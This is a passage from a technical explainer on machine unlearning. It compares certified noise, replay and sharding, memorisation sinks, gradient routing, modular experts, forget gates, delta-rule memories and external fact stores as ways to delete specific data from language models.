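Part of that disadvantage is avoidable. Differential privacy has to hide one example in any possible data set. Unlearning only has to hide the forget set given the retained data the developer actually has, and *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows that this needs less noise. For example, if the middle three of 999 numbers are 49, 50 and 51, adding one more number shifts the median by at most 0.5. But differential privacy must also cover a set of 500 zeros and 499 hundreds, where adding one more hundred moves the median from 0 to 50.

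### Whether noise can beat retraining

The savings on CIFAR-10 may not come from anything the original model had learned. In one run by Koloskova and colleagues, weight decay halved every weight at each of 30 noisy steps, leaving less than a billionth of each weight's original value. Each step also added noise with a total length of about 35, while the original model's weights had a total length of at most 20. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and then ordinary fine-tuning overtook retraining within about one pass through the data. They concluded that some useful information had survived.

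*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives an argument that casts doubt on whether the method is faster than retraining. The guarantee holds for any two starting models, including one with random weights. If the method almost always reaches 40% accuracy in ten passes from the trained model, it must usually do so from random weights too. With ε = 1, a 1% failure rate from the trained model could rise to at most about 2.7% from random weights. Starting from random weights is a form of retraining, so the ordinary retraining used for comparison was probably slower than necessary. A method with a guarantee this broad can't be both accurate and meaningfully faster than the fastest retraining.

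Larger networks have a further problem because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. At the same σ, it would be about 630 times as long for 8 billion weights as for 20,000. Dolgova and Stich applied standard noisy fine-tuning to a small image transformer, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps.

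The developer can make two changes. The first is to add noise to one block of weights at a time and leave the others fixed, so that each step does less damage. The second is to replace the limit C₀ with an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models are. In a test that deleted one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the model had 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and deletion took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. However, the guarantee then depends on the estimate, which required training ten pairs of models with and without some of the data. That extra training is only worthwhile if the developer can reuse the estimate for many similar requests.

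The table compares the methods. Costs are shares of full retraining, and accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost of one request | Extra storage | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, 20 shards of 10 slices | Exact | 3.5% on average | 20 models and their checkpoints | Under 2 on simple tasks, up to 19 on ImageNet (with 50 slices) |
| Replay from checkpoints | Exact, if the reference run leaves the same gaps | 50% on average, almost 100% for early data | Checkpoints and a small log | None from the method itself |
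| Subtraction using a checkpoint | None | Short training on the forget set and a sample of equal size | One early checkpoint | Varies, with no proved limit |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Certified | 50% to 94%, to reach the same accuracy | None | Over 68 in a larger network |
| Noisy fine-tuning in blocks | Certified, if the distance estimate is right | 2%, plus the estimate | None | About 3 in one test |

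### Early or late

Replay takes the least computation for data that came late in training, but late data also tend to affect the model more strongly, so Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early. Deleting a text from the first quarter of the run by replay would mean repeating at least three quarters of the run. If the text had appeared only in the last quarter, replay would repeat at most a quarter, but the model would be more likely to recite the text until it was deleted. Yu and colleagues found that gradient ascent also tends to be less effective on text placed late.

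Placing text early in training can protect people who never request deletion, because the model may forget it as training continues. But forgetting isn't guaranteed, since early documents left as much of a trace as late ones in OLMo 2. A developer who relies on early text fading would have to check that it did. If it didn't, removing it would mean replaying training from near the start, which takes more compute than replaying from any later point.

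A developer who is prepared to replay part of training can hold back the data most likely to draw deletion requests and train on them in a short final stage. If this stage makes up 1% of the run, deleting anything in it means repeating at most that 1%, plus any post-training that followed. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea within fine-tuning. The model is trained on slices of data in sequence, and a deletion makes everything learned from the affected slice onwards unusable. If three slices have a 50%, 40% and 10% chance of containing the next deletion, training on them in that order preserves an average of 0.6 slices' worth of training. The reverse order preserves 1.4.

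When the developer doesn't know which slices of data are likely to be deleted, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several copies of the model on the slices in rotated orders, such as 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1. Each slice comes last in one copy, so that copy keeps two thirds of its training if the slice has to be deleted. This takes three times as much fine-tuning before any request arrives.

Whether to place sensitive text early or late in training depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can replace it after a deletion, so late placement works well because a replay then takes little compute. Once people have downloaded an open model, a replay can't change their copies, so its developer has more reason to place sensitive text early, where it may fade before release, or to leave it out.

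## Giving removable information its own parameters

A developer can train a single network and control which of its weights each text changes, instead of splitting the data among many networks. If the unwanted material ends up in a known group of weights, she can meet a deletion request by setting those weights to zero, with little or no further training.

Most of these designs work on a language model's neurons, which are grouped by the thousand into layers between the attention layers. Each neuron calculates one activation from its layer's input, multiplies it by its own output weights, and adds the result to the layer's output. Setting the activation to zero removes the neuron's contribution without changing any weights.

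### Neurons that collect repeated text

In *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), 70% of the neurons in each layer are shared, so they are active for every text. The rest are memorisation sinks. Each document has an identifying number that determines which 30% of the sinks are active while the model trains on it, so the same sinks are active whenever the document recurs. After training, the developer switches off all the sinks.

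The shared neurons can also memorise a repeated document, but they lose it because other texts keep overwriting them. A variant of the two-weight model can show this. The prediction for item A is now s + m, where the shared weight s is active for every item and the sink weight m only for A. The target is 1 for A and 0 for all other items, which use s alone. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

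The first step on A raises both weights to 0.5, which gets A exactly right. A step on any other item then halves s to 0.25 but leaves m alone, because m is switched off. The model now predicts 0.75 for A, and the next step on A raises each weight by 0.125, to s = 0.375 and m = 0.625. Each further round, with one step on another item and then one on A, cuts s by a quarter, and m rises by the amount s lost. After ten rounds, s is 0.03 and m is 0.97. If the developer sets m to zero, the model predicts 0.03 for A, close to what a model never trained on A would predict.

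Ghosal and colleagues proved bounds for a simplified network that follow the same pattern. After N training steps, k of them on the repeated text, the score that a group of neurons gives to the text's correct next token behaves roughly like

η · [k · a − (N − k) · p · ε · c]

Here p is the share of other texts for which these neurons are active, and ε measures how similar their activations are for the repeated text and for other texts. The positive numbers a and c depend on the model's probabilities. Shared neurons have a p of 1, while sinks had a p of 0.3 in the main tests, so sinks lose much less to other texts. The method worked poorly when p was 0.7.

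The formula also implies that the shared neurons would keep a text if ε is close to zero, because other training would hardly affect them. The rare sequences that Pythia recites seem to be stored in directions where ε is this small. Timing also matters, because in the small model an item that appears once, at the very end of training, leaves as much in the shared weight as in the sink.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 344 million weights on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. An ordinary model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss near zero. With the sinks switched off, their model's loss on the repeated stories was about 66% of that of a model that had not memorised them. It did about as well on new stories as the ordinary model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. Late in training, the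 shared neurons' loss on the repeated stories began to rise, which is consistent with other text overwriting what those neurons had memorised.

Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated children's stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and new ones. The remaining gap could still matter if the repeated text were someone's address. They did not test whether an attacker could extract the stories.

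These experiments switched off every sink at once, so they show how to remove memorised text in general rather than one chosen document. Two documents share about 30% of their sinks on average, so switching off only the sinks for the woman's forum post would also remove some of what the model had memorised from other documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), by the same researchers, instead gives each source of text its own sparse set of sinks, which a developer can disable to unlearn that source.

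Copies also need the same identifier. The method still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. In the larger runs, the identifier was a hash, a number computed from the document's tokens, so a copy with one word changed would normally activate different sinks.

### Sending updates to chosen weights

A developer who wants to remove a whole subject can label the texts about it and let them change only certain weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed this approach. In its simplest form, the training step becomes

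w_new = w_old − η · M(x) · ∇L(w_old; x)

where M(x) is a list with a 1 for every weight that text x may change and a 0 for every other weight. The whole network still takes part in the prediction. After training, the developer deletes the weights assigned to the unwanted subject.

Cloud and colleagues tried this method, gradient routing, on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the data. They added neurons to the model and sent the updates from selected words in these stories mainly to those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and repaired the model with a few training steps on other stories. Filtering out the forest stories before training worked better than gradient routing if all of them were labeled. But with some labels missing, gradient routing removed more than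 filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. The model also got worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

A larger test used a model with 700 million weights and only 20 labelled tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the assigned neurons raised the loss on virology texts by 1.69 nats per token, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. Cloud and colleagues next trained the model briefly on web text, and then on two virology examples to see how much knowledge would return. The loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text. Most of the initial rise was therefore general damage that a little training could repair.

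Such damage occurs partly because the other weights learn to rely on the ones the developer will delete. Suppose m in the small model has reached 1 and stays switched on while the model trains on the other items, whose target is 0. Training then pushes s to −1 to cancel m, and deleting m leaves a prediction of −1 instead of 0. When Ghosal and colleagues used gradient routing to isolate repeated stories, removing the assigned neurons did more damage the longer the model had trained. The general neurons had also learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made the model worse even before the removal.

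Selective gradient masking reduces this dependence by switching off the removable weights for some of the ordinary text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, divide the training data as follows:

| Text | Removable weights during prediction | Weights that the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Removable only |
| Unlabelled | On | All |
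| Labelled as safe to keep | Off | Shared only |

The third group trains the shared weights to work alone. In a test on Wikipedia, this group contained only a tenth of the articles outside the unwanted subject.

### Why unlabelled text follows

Unlabelled texts about the unwanted subject can change every weight, but Cloud and colleagues found that much of the learning from these texts still goes into the removable weights, an effect they named absorption. They attribute it to labelled texts first building up useful features in the removable weights. These features then help to predict unlabelled texts on the same subject, which leaves less error for the shared weights to correct.

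In the small model, three steps on labelled texts with a target of 1 bring m to 0.875 and leave s at 0. An unlabelled text with the same target then produces an error of −0.125, so its step raises each weight by 0.0625. If the unlabelled text had come first, it would have raised s to 0.5. A filter does not protect s in this way, because it removes the labelled texts that would have raised m.

The effect can extend beyond exact matches. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and directed the updates for predicting the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activations. That position also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had not labelled those three words.

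Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted information still reaches the shared weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the removable weights, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and just 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of those 965,000 tokens to the 144 million unlabelled ones, was 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns from every Spanish text that the filter misses.

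Gradient measurements partly support the explanation. Relative to the size of the weights, unlabelled Spanish text produced larger updates in the removable weights than in the shared ones. But in the shared weights, the updates from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates must also matter, but they did not measure it.

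Absorption makes missing labels less of a problem for a broad subject like Spanish, whose distinctive words and patterns make it easy to tell apart from English. An address in a forum post has no comparable set of distinctive features, so labels on other addresses are unlikely to isolate it.

### Computation and relearning

The Wikipedia test used a model with 254 million weights and 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% came from biology articles. Shilov and colleagues compared selective masking with two filters. The narrow one removed biology articles, and the broad one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The first three rows of the table show how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A negative number means it would have needed more. The last row shows how many steps of retraining brought the loss on biology down to the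 ordinary model's level.

| | Selective masking | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Steps to relearn biology | 350 | 325 | 350 |

All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones saw more text on general topics and did better on them. Selective masking removed slightly more biology than the broad filter and did less harm to related subjects. Biology knowledge is probably scattered through medical articles, and absorption would draw some of it into the removable weights.

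A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject, relearned biology in only 50 steps. Selective masking resisted relearning about as well as leaving the articles out. Part of its lead over the narrow filter came from the masked model being slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared models with equal losses on general topics, the masked and narrowly filtered models took about the same number of steps to relearn biology.

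The strictest masking also made the model poor at biology before deletion, because only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer could learn what was specific to the labelled articles. An ordinary model could have matched it on biology with 85% less computation. Adding more removable neurons and training some weights on all texts reduced that figure to 30%, but it also reduced the figure after deletion from 99% to 88%. Developers who want to use the information until someone asks for its removal therefore have to accept less complete removal.

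### A module for each subject

A developer can give each subject its own small module to switch on or off, instead of reserving a single group of weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained such models with up to 5 billion weights. They wanted to let a company offer virology knowledge, for example, only to approved laboratories.

Training on a text about virology always updates the virology module, but it updates the shared weights only with a probability the developer chooses. Raising this probability lets the model learn more from the text, but also leaves more virology knowledge in the model when the module is off. For some of the general text, the developer also turns on a randomly chosen module during training, so that the shared weights work with or without it.

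The main test used a model with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off modules gave nearly the same results as training a separate model without the corresponding subjects. One training run covered all combinations of modules, while training just the five models in the comparison separately would have taken five times as much computation.

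Roland and colleagues then removed half of the labels. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss on the unwanted subjects, so lower scores mean better removal. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered models 0.85. When they increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 on children's stories, the unwanted topics became somewhat easier to predict with the modules off but remained clearly separate.

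In another test on children's stories, with every label correct, removal looked much weaker. The modular model scored 0.77 on topics whose modules were off, and a model that had never seen those topics scored 0.78. Most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories, so neither switching off the module nor leaving the topic out of training can remove it. In the tests on four technical subjects, scores for removed subjects fell as the models grew, probably because larger models learn more that is specific to each subject.

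These models had not gone through instruction training or other post-training, which could blur the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing during post-training, in models with up to 32 billion weights. It sends updates into adapters attached to a frozen pre-trained model, so removing an adapter cannot remove anything already stored in the frozen model.

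### An expert for each data owner

The designs described so far require one developer to hold all the data. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, each data owner trains a module on their own data and shares only the module. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a network in which each neuron layer has several versions, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses which experts process each token.

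The institute first trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each owner receives a copy and adds an expert, which starts out identical to the public one. She then trains the new expert on her data while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because all owners train alongside the same frozen model, their experts can work together later without joint training. The owner also trains a list of numbers rᵢ for the router, which starts as an average description of her documents. For a token with activations x, the router gives her expert the score

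rᵢ · x + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a negative number that keeps the expert from being chosen too readily. The four experts with the highest scores process the token. To withdraw her data, the owner has the developer delete her expert and its rᵢ.

Shi and colleagues built a version with 37 billion weights by combining the public model with seven other experts. Those seven were trained on collections such as news, computer code and Reddit posts, chosen to stand in for private data. The table shows test scores out of 100.

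| | Public model only | Mathematics expert only | All eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tests | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 50.6 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 42.6 | 80.7 |

Removing the news expert made the full model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. But the public model still scores 76 on news without that expert, so the ability to write similar articles remains after an owner withdraws hers.

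Keeping the data apart reduced accuracy somewhat. A smaller version with four experts scored 47.8 on average. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained on all the data together, scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run, because four experts process each token instead of one.

Deletion is exact in the basic version, since no other weight ever depended on the owner's data. The scores for all eight experts come from a version in which the developer also tunes the router on public texts that resemble each owner's collection. This tuning raised the average from 51.3 to 52.4, but it also makes the remaining router weights depend slightly on every owner's collection. For exact deletion, the developer would have to repeat the tuning without the owner who left.

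Shi and colleagues tested whether others could extract an owner's text by giving models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and having them continue each opening ten times. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word. The public model, which had not been trained on the collection, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation.

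### Limits on what a developer can remove

All these designs require someone to decide before training what may later need to be removed. A developer might foresee a request to remove virology, but she is unlikely to have a label for one woman's forum post. She could create a module for personal addresses in general, and would have to remove everyone's addresses to delete the one in the post. With memorisation sinks she needs only document identifiers, but removing the post's sinks would leave those of a public register with the same address, because the register has a different identifier. If the post belongs to a large owner's collection in FlexOlmo, the developer can remove the owner's whole expert or have it retrained without the post. Training an expert took 50 billion tokens in the tests.

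Useful skills also don't divide neatly into the categories people ask to remove. If unwanted texts can update the shared weights, some of what they teach stays after deletion, but blocking those updates also keeps the shared weights from learning general lessons from the texts. Removing biology made the Wikipedia model worse at medicine, and no choice of weights could avoid this entirely, because medicine requires some biological knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could restore some of a removed ability by putting the missing information in the prompt.

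A separate module for each person would take far too much memory at the sizes tested so far. Each added expert in FlexOlmo has about 4.3 billion weights, so a thousand owners would need more than 4 trillion. The modules for technical subjects in the 800-million-weight model had 49 million weights each, so a million modules of that size would need 49 trillion. Smaller modules would help, but a layer has only a few thousand neurons to assign. If different people's information is stored in the same neurons, deleting one person's information damages the others'.

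*LACUNA* (2026), a test of whether unlearning methods find the right weights, shows roughly how finely developers can divide a large model today. It used gradient masks to write personal profiles into known weights of OLMo models with up to 7 billion weights. The people were divided into six groups, each given 5% of the available weights. The software stores one bit per mask for each weight, so a 32-bit number per weight can hold up to 32 masks. Memorisation sinks avoid this storage by recalculating each mask from the document's identifier, but the masks still overlap.

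Finally, switching a module off does not erase it. A company that sells virology knowledge to approved laboratories has to keep the module, and anyone who obtains the file can switch it back on. To meet a deletion request, the developer has to delete the module from every copy of the model, including back-ups.

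## Networks that do have an erase operation: forget gates and addressable memories

Ordinary training gives a developer no way to erase one item from the weights, but many neural networks do have a forgetting mechanism, and some use it on every token. It acts on the running state, the numbers a network carries forward as it reads a text. Such a network may erase the woman's address from its running state within a few sentences of reading it in a prompt, but the mechanism does not remove an address learned in training, which is stored in the weights.

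### Gates that learn what to drop

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a state of fixed size from each token to the next. The best-known design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found a weakness in it. On a continuous stream of input, with no marked points at which to reset the state, the state could keep growing until the network broke down. They added a forget gate:

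fₜ = σ(U xₜ + V hₜ₋₁ + b)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + gₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

Here c is the state, xₜ is the current input and hₜ₋₁ is the network's previous output. U, V and b are weights, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The last term adds new content c̃ₜ, scaled by a second gate gₜ. A forget gate of 1 keeps the old number, and a forget gate of 0 erases it. A number whose gate stays at 0.99 keeps 37% of its value after 100 steps, while at 0.5 it keeps less than 0.1% after ten. Gers and colleagues tested the gate on continuous versions of standard problems. Every algorithm without it failed, including the original LSTM, while the LSTM with forget gates solved them easily.

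Ordinary training sets the gate's weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the gradient is multiplied by fₜ at each step as it passes backwards through the state, so it reaches far back into the text where the gate is close to 1. An error late in a text can therefore change how the network treats something it read much earlier. If keeping a detail would have improved the later prediction, training moves the gate towards keeping such details, and otherwise towards dropping them. Nobody can specify what the gate should drop, because its only inputs are the text and the network's own previous output, and training determines how it responds to them.

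Networks without forget gates also discard much of their input when trained on prediction. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a second network to reconstruct a 512-token text from a model's final activations at the last token. It recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token, 4.7% from an untrained one, and 33.5% from one trained to reproduce its input. A next-token model can look back at the whole text, so training puts little pressure on it to store the text in the last token's activations.

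Looking back is expensive, though. A transformer's attention layers store two lists of numbers for every token, a key that serves as an address and a value that holds the content, so their memory grows with the text. Linear attention adds everything into one table S of fixed size instead:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

The product vₜ kₜᵀ is a table of each number in the value multiplied by each number in the key. To read what is stored under a key, the network multiplies S by that key. In the original version α is always 1, so the network never removes anything and the stored items increasingly interfere with each other. Gated linear attention and the state-space model Mamba-2 calculate αₜ from the current token, so αₜ acts as a forget gate for the whole table. *Test-time regression* (2025) notes that forgetting older tokens in this way significantly improves performance. *Forgetting Transformer*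 (2025) adds such a gate to ordinary attention.

Some neuroscientists think forgetting is useful in brains too. Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that memory exists to guide decisions, and that losing some memories helps by reducing the influence of outdated information and keeping the details of single events from obscuring what the events have in common. *The brain in motion*, a review of how groups of neurons change over time, cites them for the view that memory needs flexibility as well as persistence. In this account, as with the forget gate, what disappears depends on what is useful, and a person cannot choose a memory to erase.

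### Erasing what is stored under a key

A single gate for the whole table is a blunt tool. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, point out that if Mamba-2 needs to forget one association, it has to weaken all of them equally. The delta rule, which dates from 1960, is more selective. Before writing a new value, it reads what the table already holds under that key and removes it:

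Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ (Sₜ₋₁ kₜ − vₜ) kₜᵀ

The old value is Sₜ₋₁ kₜ. If the key has length 1 and β is 1, the new value replaces the old one completely. If the new value is zero, the step only erases.

If each value is a single number and each key is a pair of numbers, the table is also a pair of numbers, and the network reads a value by taking the dot product of the table and the key. If the network adds the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 10 under the key (0, 1), the table becomes (5, 10). To erase the first value, the network reads 5 and subtracts 5 × (1, 0), which leaves (0, 10). Reading with the second key still gives 10, because the two keys are at right angles.

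If the second key is (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, it overlaps with the first by 0.6. Adding both values gives the table (5, 0) + (6, 8) = (11, 8). Reading with the first key now gives 11, because 6 of it comes from the second value. Erasing the first key's content leaves (0, 8), and reading with the second key then gives 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, or 64% of the 10 stored there. In general, erasing one key leaves the fraction 1 − (overlap)² of a value stored under another.

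A table can hold only as many keys at right angles to one another as each key has numbers, so some keys will inevitably overlap over a long text. Yang and colleagues combined the delta rule with a gate for the whole table in Gated DeltaNet. They compared it with Mamba-2, which has only the gate, and DeltaNet, which has only the delta rule. Each model had 1.3 billion weights and had to find one item hidden in a long text. The results table shows the percentage found.

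| Hidden item and length of text | Mamba-2 | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key, 8,000 tokens | 30.4 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Number, 4,000 tokens | 56.2 | 18.6 | 92.2 |
| Long identifier, 4,000 tokens | 4.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Mamba-2 found 99.2% of the pass keys in texts of 1,000 tokens, so most of its failures at 8,000 probably come from fading. DeltaNet kept the pass keys but did badly on the numbers. Yang and colleagues argue that the delta rule changes only one association at a time and cannot quickly clear away irrelevant material.

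In Gated DeltaNet, the same number β sets how much old content a step erases and how much new content it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) gives erasing and writing separate gates, so the network can erase something without writing anything in its place. At 1.3 billion weights, this design did best overall in a comparison with Gated DeltaNet, two Mamba versions and another recent variant. It is the closest of these designs to having a delete command, but the network still calculates both gates from the current token, using trained weights. If a user types "forget that address", the gates will erase the address only if training happened to make them respond that way.

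### Subtracting what a fact wrote

In the example with overlapping keys, erasing everything under the first key damaged the second value because part of that value was stored there too. Subtracting exactly what the first item wrote, (5, 0), would have left (6, 8) in the table, and reading with the second key would have returned 10.

Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, built a memory from which a fact can be erased. The memory, called the notebook, is a list of 2,048 numbers attached to a small model that reads text byte by byte. Every possible byte has a fixed random key, and the last seven bytes together form the key under which the notebook stores the next one. A write gate, whose only input is the latest 16 bytes, sets the strength of each write. Neither the keys nor the gate depends on what the notebook already holds, so the same passage always produces the same writes, and the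 notebook is the sum of all its writes. To erase a fact, Fountzoulas recalculated its writes from its text and subtracted them from the notebook.

The test texts were 512 bytes long and contained five facts, each a short key paired with a short value, among random filler words. Before the subtraction, the model recalled 82.5% of the bytes of the value chosen for erasure. Afterwards it recalled 4.3%, against 3.8% by chance, and it still recalled 84.1% for the other four facts. In texts four times as long, longer than any in its training, recall of the erased fact fell from 81.0% to 3.1%. Predictions of the erased value from the notebook alone were also at chance, so the rest of the model was not overriding a fact that the notebook still held.

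The delta rule would not have worked here because each key spreads its content evenly over the whole notebook, so erasing along one key weakens everything by the same small amount. Subtraction works because the fact's text is available and shows exactly what the model wrote. Fountzoulas also tested a version in which each write slightly fades the earlier contents, to stop clutter from building up in long texts. In that version, the subtraction would have to account for how much the fact had faded since it was written.

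The models had at most 3.4 million weights, and the notebook added little to a model that read whole words instead of bytes. Fountzoulas presents the method as meeting the GDPR's right to erasure, but it removes only what the model has read in the current text. Anyone who has the rest of that text could get the same result by emptying the notebook and having the model reread the text without the fact. An address the model learned in training would be in its ordinary weights, which the subtraction leaves unchanged.

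### Memories that train while in use

Some recent designs blur the line between running state and weights. In Google's Titans models, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, introduced, the memory is itself a small neural network, and gradient steps keep changing its weights while the model reads. The loss for each token is the squared distance between the value that the memory M returns for the token's key and the value it should return. The update is

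Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + sₜ

sₜ = ηₜ sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

The second line is gradient descent with momentum, and the factor (1 − αₜ) applies weight decay. In ordinary training the decay is weak and follows a schedule the developer sets. Titans calculates the decay from the current token, so it acts as a forget gate. At αₜ = 0 the memory keeps everything, and at αₜ = 1 it drops all its old weights. A full reset would also need ηₜ to be 0, because the momentum still carries earlier gradients. Like Mamba-2's gate, the decay weakens everything in the memory at once.

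Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni report that Titans can handle texts of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified.

If such a memory restarts with each text, deletion is easy, because whatever it learned disappears when the text ends. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) aims for models that keep learning after release, which requires a memory that lasts. It proposes a chain of memory blocks that update at different intervals. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while blocks that update less often keep it longer. A slower block may still hold information that a faster one has overwritten, and in some versions that information can return to the faster block through the weights from which it restarts.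 This protects the model against overwriting but makes deletion harder, because what a developer cleared from an address in one block might return from another.

### Why ordinary weights have no such operation

Training can itself be described as writing to a memory. For one layer of a network, Behrouz and colleagues write the gradient step as

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + η vₜ xₜᵀ

where the layer's input xₜ is the key, and the value vₜ is the direction in which the layer's output should change to lower the loss. This looks like linear attention, but in linear attention the value does not depend on what the table already holds. In training it does, because the network calculates the error with its current weights. In the two-weight model, three steps on the same item A wrote 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The text of an item is therefore not enough to work out what it wrote.

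A complete log would supply those numbers, but subtracting them would not undo the item's effect on later updates. Erasing by key has the same problem. After the two-weight model trains on A and then on C, erasing A's key sets the prediction for A to 0 but leaves the second weight at −0.48, so the model predicts −0.384 for C instead of the correct 0.

In a deep network, a document does not have a fixed key either. Each of its tokens gives every layer a different input, and those inputs change whenever training changes the layers below. Running the forum post through the finished model would show its current keys, but earlier training steps changed the weights along older ones. The post's keys also overlap with those of other texts. Suppose the post has 200 tokens and a developer erases all their keys from a layer with 4,096 inputs. Even if the keys of other texts pointed in random directions,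 the layer would lose about 5% of what it computes for each text, and more for texts that resemble the post.

It is possible to build erasing into ordinary training. Behrouz and colleagues propose a rule called Delta Gradient Descent, which applies the delta rule to a network's weights:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ (I − η′ xₜ xₜᵀ) − η′ ∇L(Wₜ; xₜ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves W unchanged, and η′ is a step size. Before each update, the rule weakens the layer's response to the current input. Its purpose is to help models learn from data whose items depend on each other, such as the tokens of a text. The rule would not let a developer delete the forum post, because each step weakens whatever the layer holds in the direction of the current input, no matter which text put it there.

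## Keeping facts in a store outside the weights

If training never pushes a model to predict the woman's address, nobody has to remove it from the weights later. The model can still look it up in a store outside the weights, such as a database or memory bank, and deleting the address then means deleting an entry there. This is consistent with Feldman's argument, which implies that an accurate system must keep many rare details, but not that it must keep them in the weights.

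### Leaving looked-up words out of the loss

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small language models this way in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Later papers call the design a limited memory language model.

The work starts with the training text. An annotating model looks for facts that consist of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Peru, capital, Lima. It copies each fact into the database and inserts a lookup into the text just before the value:

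The capital of Peru is [look up: Peru, capital → Lima] Lima

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, annotated a small sample. Because it could read ahead, it added some lookups that nobody could have predicted from the preceding words. Zhao and colleagues discarded the lookups whose queries were hardest for a second model to predict, then used the rest to train a cheaper annotator with 8 billion weights. This annotator extracted 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

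Training uses the ordinary loss with one change:

L(w) = −Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w), where t skips the values that lookups return

The "Lima" inside the lookup adds nothing to the loss, so no gradient pushes the model to predict it. The second "Lima", in the sentence itself, does add to the loss, but the model can copy it from the lookup. An ordinary model that gives "Lima" a probability of 0.25 gets a push of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on the word's score. A model that has learned to copy might give it 0.99, which leaves a push of only 0.01. Early in training, before the model copies reliably, more of the fact may get into the weights. The loss also covers the query, so the weights can store the fact that a certain woman has a home address on record, even if they do not store the address.

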